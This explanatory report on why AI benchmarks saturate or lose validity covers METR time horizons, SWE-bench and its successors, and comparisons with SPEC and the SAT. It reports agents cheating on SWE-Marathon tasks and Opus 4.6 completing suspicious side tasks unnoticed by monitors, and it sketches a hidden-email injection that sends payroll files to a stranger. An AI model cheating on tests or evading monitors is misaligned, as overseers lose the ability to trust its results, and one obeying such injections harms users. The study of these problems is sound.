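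The biology results were mixed. Opus 4.6 was the first Anthropic model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a set of short computational biology tests. But when experts with PhDs used the model to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, graders found an average of 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have been concerned only by an average below 1.8. The company had lowered that limit from 4.5 after consulting experts, which made it harder for a result to raise concern, but 6.6 is above both limits.

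The trial shows that a test can still help rule out a risk if it closely resembles the harmful act in question. But such trials are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Participants using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 critical failures, while those using the newer Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. A third group, using Opus 4.6, had three days. The differences between models may partly reflect the extra time.

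#### From capability to effects

Anthropic couldn't say how close Opus 4.6 was to the research threshold, so it prepared a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. It had promised such reports for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy wouldn't depend on subjective estimates of capability. In these reports, the company has to show that the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable, instead of showing that the model is incapable of the dangerous work.

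By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold based on AI's effects, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold is met if AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI's contribution rather than from more computing power or other inputs. This threshold doesn't depend on a fixed benchmark that could saturate, but somebody has to estimate the speed of research and its causes.

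METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attempted this with access to internal evidence. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes that it already has. The lower end of METR's interval is well below two, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic has met the threshold.

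Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers can learn little about danger from a saturated benchmark, but they can at least rerun it.

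Experiments with people can measure a model's usefulness on a scale with no maximum score, and without a company's internal data. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much more useful one model is than another on one task. To help rule out dangerous capabilities, the study would also need a comparison with people working without AI and a threshold for concern.

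### METR's time horizon

METR tried to replace percentage scores with a scale that has a natural meaning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results.

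METR asks contractors to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. On the same curve, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

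Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project would finish faster.

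#### More tasks and a different trend

METR's time-horizon scale has no upper limit, but the tasks used to measure it only go up to a certain length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so in January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, often because the instructions were confusing or the scoring was faulty. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

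The revision changed the trend as well as the precision of the estimates. The horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 165 days on the old task suite and every 131 days on the new one. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the new suite measured a slightly different quantity. METR also re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had old results, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

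#### Why the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain

In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, half the predicted figure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for that estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the tasks being nearly saturated.

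METR's formula shows why the interval became so wide. The table gives predicted success rates for three possible horizons, with *β* set to 0.6, roughly the value METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply.

| Horizon | 1-hour task | 8-hour task | 30-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 73% | 44% | 26% |
| 12 hours | 82% | 56% | 37% |
| 66 hours | 93% | 78% | 62% |

Suppose all 31 long tasks took eight hours and were independent of one another. A model with a true success rate of 56% would then score between about 39% and 74% roughly 95% of the time. In the formula, those scores correspond to horizons of about 4 and 44 hours. METR's own calculation uses all the tasks and also lets *β* vary, but it has the same problem. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, so a model with a 66-hour horizon would be expected to succeed at least half the time on every task.

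The upper end of the interval matters most when ruling out a capability. In January, the interval for Opus 4.5 ended at 729 minutes, or about 12 hours. Someone worried about models that can do a 40-hour week of work could have cited that as evidence that Opus 4.5 couldn't do so yet. The same argument fails for Opus 4.6 because its interval includes 40 hours, even though the model's most likely horizon is far shorter.

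Choices in the analysis also matter more when a model's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks in the suite. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The estimate would have dropped despite the better performance because a few odd failures on easy tasks would no longer flatten the fitted curve. Leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. In March, METR also corrected a mistake in the fit, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

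The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value, and that correcting for noise in the lengths might lower the leading horizons by about 30%. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The two corrections have opposite effects, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

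Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly harder for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress in the underlying ability.

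On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

#### The update of November 2026

METR's next revision, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon, or the length of task that models can complete, doubles about every 3.6 months.

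This restored some headroom, but the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If the estimates for the longer tasks are as inaccurate as METR found its earlier ones to be, one in five tasks rated at 40 hours would take less than 10 hours or more than 160.

In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements can both be true only if the bar was lower than what METR would need for its own research. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

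These tasks may be closer to the work that would let AI automate AI research, but there are few of them and their grades depend on the opinions of a small staff. They can show that models have improved, but they give little basis for predicting when a model will produce an evaluation that METR would use. A developer would want that prediction before relying on models' weakness at this work.

### The cost of longer tasks

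One way to keep up would be to build longer tasks and time skilled people on them. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours, which would cost $320,000 at $100 an hour or $960,000 at $300 an hour. METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, so if half of the attempts failed, it would need 6,400 hours to get the same number of usable times. These figures exclude designing the tasks and checking the scoring.

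The delay may be a bigger problem than the money. Ten specialists working 40 hours a week would need eight weeks for the 3,200 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by more than 40% in that time. Because a task twice as long takes twice as many hours to time, the cost of keeping the same number of properly measured tasks near the limit of the best models would also double every 3.6 months. This helps explain why METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks in January.

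### When safety scores follow general ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined one way a test can lose validity without saturating. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single score, weighting the benchmarks to spread the models' scores as far apart as possible. Then they compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The rankings matched closely for many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress in safety.

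Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 80% on a safety benchmark, up from 60%. If other models of similar ability also score about 80%, whatever their developers did about safety, the rise is weak evidence about the developer's safety work. Models still get different scores on this benchmark, but mostly because they differ in ability.

A high correlation with general ability doesn't prove that a safety test is worthless, because some harm comes from incompetence. A model that calculates drug doses becomes safer when it makes fewer mistakes, so a good test of its safety should correlate with its ability. The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. Among models of very different sizes, ability will largely determine almost any score, while differences in safety training may matter more among five leading models of similar strength. The models that Ren and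 colleagues studied also predate today's agents, so researchers would have to recalculate the correlations before applying them to current systems.

Ability is a much poorer guide to intentional harm. A model that knows more chemistry can give more accurate safety advice, but it is also more useful to a poisoner. For this kind of risk, a safety score that rises with general ability could reassure people while the danger grows.

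METR's horizon has a related problem, because success on neat tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to ordinary work. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam compared METR's chart with internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. At an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of this gap may arise because employees know their projects and finish the same work faster than the contractors whose times METR used.

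The gap between METR's checkable tasks and office work doesn't make every dangerous use less likely. Some harmful tasks may be more like the checkable ones, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, whereas a company's employees often disagree about whether a report is good.

### Agents too weak to do harm

An agent can get a good safety score because it is too clumsy to finish the harmful act. Suppose evaluators hide an instruction in an email that tells an office agent to send the payroll file to a stranger. The attack succeeds only if the agent follows the instruction and then completes all the steps:

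attack success rate = share of attempts in which the agent obeys × share of those that it completes

An older agent obeys the attacker in 60% of attempts but finds and sends the right file in only 10% of those, so the attack success rate is 6%. Its successor has better safety training and obeys in only 30% of attempts, but it completes 90% of those, so its rate is 27%. The older agent looks safer by this measure, although it is twice as likely to obey the attacker. Its attack success rate would also rise if the developer gave it a better scaffold.

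Tests of whether models work against their developers may have a similar problem. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misbehaved about as often overall as its predecessor, but was better at completing suspicious side tasks without automated monitors noticing. If a model tries to cause harm as often as before but hides it better, the risk rises while the measured rate of misbehaviour stays the same.

Evaluators can tell whether an agent is resisting an attack or is just unable to carry it out by giving it a harmless task with the same steps, such as sending the payroll file to the accountant at the user's request. If the agent completes the harmless version 90% of the time and the attacker's version 5% of the time, it is resisting the attack. If it completes the harmless version 6% of the time, the 5% is almost no evidence of how it would behave once it could do the task.

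## What can be done with a worn-out benchmark?

The best response depends on how the benchmark failed. Harder tasks can make it possible to distinguish between models again, but if the benchmark no longer measures what it was meant to, its maintainers have to correct the existing tasks or measure something different. The table lists the main options.

| Response | What it restores | Main cost | Can people compare old and new scores? |
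|---|---|---|---|
| Retire the benchmark | Nothing, but people stop relying on misleading scores | The record of progress ends | Old scores only with one another |
| Repair faulty items | Validity | Expert review of the tasks | Only after regrading saved answers or rerunning the systems |
| Add harder items to the same scale | Headroom | Writing the items and estimating their difficulty | Yes on the old items, but not on the total |
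| Publish a harder successor | Headroom, and sometimes validity | A whole new set of tasks | Only if the same systems take both tests |
| Refresh the items continually | Protection against contamination | Writing new questions indefinitely | Within a release, but not directly between releases |
| Change the method (open problems, field trials, expert judgement) | Headroom, or validity for broader work | Slow or subjective grading, and few results | Usually not |

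### Retiring or extending a benchmark

A developer can retire a benchmark by no longer reporting scores on it, but can't stop others from using it if it's public. OpenAI gave up the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its own scaffold for the benchmark that same month, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of evaluators who run all of them.

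Maintainers can add harder tasks to a benchmark and keep using the old ones. If a model solves 95 of the 100 original tasks and 20 of 100 harder ones, its total score falls from 95% to 57.5% even though the model hasn't changed. Reporting the two sets separately, as Epoch AI did with Tier 4 of FrontierMath, lets readers compare scores on the original tasks with older results. Putting all the tasks on one scale requires an estimate of how hard each one is, and adding tasks can then change the estimated abilities of old models, as happened when METR enlarged its task suite.

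Another option, which takes less work, is to score only the hardest existing tasks. The systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0% on the 51 hard tasks that Dan and colleagues selected from their repaired SWE-Bench Pro. But these tasks didn't separate the top four systems, and with so few tasks, each one is worth about two percentage points.

### SWE-bench and its successors

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a problem reported on GitHub that the project later fixed. As in SWE-Bench Pro, hidden tests check the agent's changes. The projects' developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so other correct solutions can fail them.

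#### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI repaired SWE-bench by removing doubtful tasks. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three people rating each one. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of the tasks and the description was too vague in 38.3%. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, and GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

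The model was the same, so the rise came from the choice of tasks. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, which explains part of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that removing impossible tasks mattered too. The screening also removed some tasks that models could solve. If Verified's 500 tasks are typical of those that passed the screening, GPT-4o must have solved about 8% of the rejected ones.

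Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the task description didn't specify. One set of tests used a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so solutions that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

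The 59.4% is a share of the hard tasks only, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If models couldn't pass any of these and all the other tasks were sound, the highest possible score was about 84%, less than three points above the record.

But models could pass some faulty tasks if they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description. This shows that they had seen those tasks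 in training, so a higher score on Verified could reflect better recall rather than better programming. OpenAI's questioning didn't measure how many points this added to their scores.

#### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built its 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and took two precautions against contamination. They chose open-source projects whose licences they expected to deter AI developers from training on the code, and they bought private code from start-ups for the other 276 tasks. They published 731 of the open-source tasks and held back the other 858 to check later whether models had become too specialised in the public ones. The tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 107 lines of code on average, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need changes to only one or two lines.

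*SWE-Bench Pro*, the launch post by Scale AI, which built the benchmark, reports that most top models scored over 70% on SWE-Bench Verified but that the best, GPT-5, reached only 23.3% on Pro. Deng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public tasks with the same scaffold, so other settings, such as the limits on each attempt, probably differed. The choice of starting score affects how fast progress appears. OpenAI later wrote that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points, but the gain would be 38.5 points if measured from 41.8%.

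On the private start-up code, the best score was 17.8%, and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between the public and private scores to the difficulty of commercial code, but contamination of the public tasks could also have contributed.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and software engineers reviewing separately identified 249 (34.1%). The best model had scored 80.3%, so even if it solved every sound task, about 10 of those points must have come from broken ones. Models can pass some broken tasks because the tests are too weak to catch an incomplete solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models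 had copied the correct fix from a project's history.

OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it matters that others found similar faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found overly strict tests in 35%. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 66%, but in 223 cases they changed only the grading files. Without those cases, their figure is also 35%. The studies define faults differently, but each found them in a substantial part of the benchmark.

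#### What a repair does to old scores

At least two teams have separately produced repaired versions of SWE-Bench Pro. One, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revised 102 tasks that users and outside auditors had reported. For another, Dan and colleagues reviewed every task, repaired 391 and discarded 89. They would not change a hidden test to fit its instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures.

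Their repair took 23 engineers 404 hours. After one engineer revised an instruction, another who had not seen the original task wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The best systems then solved nearly all the remaining tasks, so the repaired benchmark was almost saturated when it was released. Some of the old version's headroom came from faulty tasks, and the repair removed it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites a rule of thumb from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, that leading models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. A repaired benchmark can rarely meet that standard.

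If maintainers repair a benchmark by changing only the grader, they can update old results by regrading saved solutions. Changing the instructions may lead agents to write different code, so evaluators have to run the agents again. That may be impossible for models that are no longer available.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the effect of regrading on SWE-bench Verified. Two AI models flagged 23% of its tasks as having overly strict tests. After one of the models loosened those tests, the researchers regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. If all the newly passing solutions are correct, each of the 30 leading submissions should gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, and 28 of the 30 should change rank.

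These gains are an upper bound, because a looser test can also accept wrong solutions. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions passed, although each submission gained only 2 to 6 tasks. Tests can also be too weak. Aggarwal and Hu describe an earlier project, SWE-ABS, that made Verified's tests stricter. About 20% of the previously passing solutions then failed, and all 30 leading submissions changed rank. An old ranking on Verified is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on a repaired version, whether the maintainers loosen tests or tighten them.

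#### Several successors at once

OpenAI named no replacement for SWE-Bench Pro, but there are now several candidates. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE is the closest to the original idea, with 113 problems from private code and much shorter prompts than Pro. In ProgramBench, agents develop new programs from an idea. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but an average attempt uses 27.2 million tokens. Leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and tried to cheat in 13.8% of attempts.

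FrontierCode changes the standard of success by grading an agent's code on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that these maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. For a set of 100 tasks, that is over 4,000 hours, about ten times what Dan and colleagues needed to repair SWE-Bench Pro.

The choice of replacement benchmark can change which AI system ranks first. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems, averages three coding tests into one index. In June 2026 it replaced its SWE-Bench Pro tasks with DeepSWE. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

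Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lists eight versions of the index between May and November 2026. In October, FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE as one of the index's three tests, and a new version of FrontierCode followed in November. Another test, which covers work in a computer terminal, went from version 2.0 to 4.1. The third kept its tasks, but the company changed the scoring rule and the AI model that grades the answers. Because all three tests changed between May and November, comparing index scores from those two months can't show how much agents improved.

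### Burnham's four features

In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham argues that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark is obsolete. The tasks used only text, experts could do them in several hours and did better than AI, and the answers were easy to grade. Burnham thinks that a new benchmark must give up at least one of these four features, and that all the alternatives take more time and money.

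The cheapest option may be to stop limiting tasks to text. Burnham and colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%, though people seem to need well under half an hour for the task. Benchmark makers can also replace short tasks with long software projects, such as writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers already use.

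When work is hard to grade, evaluators can rely on people who already judge that kind of work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. A benchmark that doesn't need humans to outperform AI can use unsolved problems, or tasks such as speeding up a program, where a system can keep improving after it has beaten people.

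None of these changes guarantees that a benchmark will last. One of Burnham's examples is GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long inputs. Claude Mythos scored 80% on it, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Burnham also suggests ARC-AGI as a visual benchmark, but its third version has since lost much of its headroom. The old approach may still be of some use, since Humanity's Last Exam largely follows it and still had headroom in September 2026.

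Burnham's argument implies that a worn-out test could reasonably be replaced in several ways. People who relied on GPQA Diamond could replace its science questions with laboratory images, a month-long research project, a paper for referees to judge or an unsolved problem. Each would measure part of what the old test measured. But a model could read images well and manage a long project badly, so the new tests might rank the same models differently without any of them being wrong. The coding tests already differ in this way, since SWE-Marathon uses longer tasks and FrontierCode is harder to grade.

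### Problems that nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI piloted in January 2026, uses problems that humans have not solved but keeps grading easy. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. This works when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. For example, if a problem asks for whole numbers that satisfy an equation, the program only has to substitute them into the equation.

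Such problems can measure models that are better than experts, and a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has found. But they are laborious to prepare, and the method excludes many important questions because a program can't check the answers. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10%, and probably less than 40%, of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so nobody knows the highest attainable score.

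Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for this benchmark. It retires each problem once an AI system or a person solves it, because a later solution would not be a new discovery. Models released six months apart may therefore be tested on different sets of problems, and the problems left for the later model may be mostly harder ones.

Judging which solutions count has also been difficult. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that the first problem AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed. Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. But according to the change log in *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI removed the problem in July because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. That may be correct, but if evaluators reconsider a problem's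 importance mainly after AI has solved it, their records will tend to understate what AI has achieved.

In August Epoch AI marked a math problem about the Mathieu group M23 as solved by humans, although one author had said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for results in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and suggested counting these as AI solutions if an analysis allows only two categories. A joint result could therefore count as human in August and as AI in September.

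*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows that a benchmark of open problems can produce comparable scores. Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems from 652 candidates and gave every model the same set and budget. Once someone publishes a solution, however, new models can learn it, and the maintainers will have to remove the problem or accept contamination.

### Does continual refreshing solve the problem?

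Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions can limit contamination. The UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* describes a benchmark that replaces all its questions every six months and delays publication of the newest ones. The benchmark was first described as "contamination-free", but the conference paper's title uses "contamination-limited". The weaker claim is more accurate, because a new question can closely resemble one that a model has already seen.

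New questions also change the difficulty of the test. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and grading rules, which makes scores comparable within that release. Comparing releases requires more information. Suppose model A scores 70% on the spring release and a newer model, B, scores 74% on the autumn release. B seems better by 4 points. But if evaluators also run A on the autumn release and it scores 76%, B is the weaker model on those questions:

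*B*(autumn) − *A*(spring) = [*B*(autumn) − *A*(autumn)] + [*A*(autumn) − *A*(spring)]

4 = −2 + 6

The −2 is the difference between the models, and the 6 is the effect of changing the questions.

Even when two releases draw their questions from the same source, a model's scores on them will differ by chance. If each release has 1,000 independent questions and the model answers 70% of such questions correctly in the long run, the scores can easily differ by up to 4 points. The top five models on LiveBench were only about one point apart, so switching releases could hide a real difference between them or create a false one.

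Running an old model again doesn't fully solve this, because the model may have memorised some of the earlier questions. If A had scored only 60% in autumn, the new questions might have been harder, or A might have lost the advantage of having seen the old ones. A model trained before either release would avoid this problem, but it may no longer be available or may be too weak to answer many of the questions. Maintainers can instead repeat some old questions in the new release, though newer models may have seen them. Statistical linking can use either repeated models or repeated questions, but a benchmark that replaces every question leaves only the repeated models.

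## How have other fields responded when their measures wore out or multiplied?

Computer makers agreed on a shared set of test programs and replace it every few years. The College Board kept its US college-entrance exam, the SAT, and adjusted the scoring scale. Psychologists have built thousands of questionnaires that few people reuse. Medical researchers are trying to agree on what every trial for a given disease should measure.

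### Computer performance

In the 1980s, manufacturers described the speed of their computers in so many ways that customers could hardly compare them. One popular unit was millions of instructions per second, but Dixit points out in *Overview of the SPEC Benchmarks* that an instruction on one kind of processor usually does much more work than one on another. Small test programs such as Dhrystone gave every computer the same task, but manufacturers could tune their compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions, to do well on them. In October 1988, four manufacturers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a nonprofit consortium that maintains industry-wide tests.

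SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs, including a compiler and a circuit simulator. For each program, SPEC divided the running time on a reference computer, the VAX 780, by the running time on the computer under test. The overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios:

SPECmark89 = (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*₁₀)^(1/10)

One of the programs, matrix300, did nothing but multiply matrices and spent 99% of its time on one line of code. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* describes how several companies bought or developed compiler technology to speed it up. On one IBM workstation, an enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times faster but had almost no effect on eight of the other programs. With that compiler, the workstation ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as the VAX did, and the other programs roughly 30 to 140 times as fast.

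A ninefold gain on one program multiplies the overall score by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25, under the formula above, so matrix300 alone raised the workstation's score by about a quarter. A buyer whose software resembled the eight unaffected programs would have noticed no difference.

The compiler makers had not necessarily cheated, because their technique can also help other programs that use large matrices. It rearranges matrix calculations so that the processor fetches data from memory less often. But SPEC had included matrix300 to test the memory system, and the rearranged program put little load on it. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite and divided the new suite's 20 programs into two groups, one for whole-number arithmetic and one for decimal arithmetic. Its members voted against combining the two groups' scores, so SPECmark89 had no direct successor.

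#### Policing and retiring the tests

SPEC kept another program, eqntott, in its 1992 revision, but it later failed in a similar way. Weicker (1995) explains in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence* that eqntott spent about 80% of its time in one small subroutine. SPEC had known this but believed no compiler could make the task trivial. Compiler makers then found several ways to speed it up. SPEC's rules banned software designed specifically for its tests, but an unusually high score didn't prove that anyone had broken the rules.

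Weicker suggests checking whether a compiler still translates other programs correctly and whether it speeds up programs that are similar, but not identical, to the test. SPEC removed eqntott from its 1995 suite and reserved the right to drop a compromised program before retiring the whole suite. It still has to enforce its rules, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that SPEC added a warning to more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler appeared to target one test.

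SPEC's tests have no maximum score because they measure running time, but they can also lose resolution. In *Fading Into The Sunset*, Reilly (1996) reports that fast computers were finishing some of the 1992 programs in less than five seconds. A timing error of a tenth of a second is 0.1% of a 100-second run but 2% of a five-second run, and a 2% error could hide a real difference between two computers.

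In July 1996 SPEC stopped selling its 1992 benchmark suite and publishing manufacturers' results from it, though people could still run their old copies. Gray (1996), in *SPEC CPU Benchmarks*, says SPEC had already decided to mark the last of these results "OBSOLETE".

#### Old and new scores

SPEC puts the year in the names of its scores, so nobody should mistake a SPECint92 result for a SPECint95 result, and it doesn't try to keep one scale across suites. The hardware site ServeTheHome reports that scores from the 2017 and 2026 suites aren't directly comparable and that SPEC provides no official conversion factor. In the site's tests, however, the new suite didn't change the established ranking of desktop processors. Customers can often reach the same decision with either suite, even if they can't calculate how much faster a new processor is than one tested only on the old suite.

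Rerunning the tests can restore the missing comparison. SPEC (2026) released its latest suite, with 52 benchmarks, in May and scheduled the previous suite's retirement for November, so manufacturers could publish results from both for six months. Old programs remain useful for much longer if someone keeps a copy. In 2021, SPEC announced an article by SPEC's John Henning, who had used the original SPECmark programs to compare a modern system with one from the 1970s.

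SPEC's members are competitors, which helps explain why they accept its tests. Dixit describes five-day workshops where members' engineers made candidate programs run on every member's machines. A program then needed a two-thirds majority in the steering committee and a vote of the general membership. This made it hard for a manufacturer to impose a program that favoured its own machines, because its rivals could resist it.

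### The SAT

Each edition of the SAT contains new questions, so some editions are harder than others. The exam's makers adjust for this using common items, questions that appear in more than one edition. Suppose autumn students do as well on the common items as spring students did, but answer two fewer of the other questions correctly on average. The groups are probably about equally able, so the autumn edition was harder. The makers can then give the same score for two fewer correct answers.

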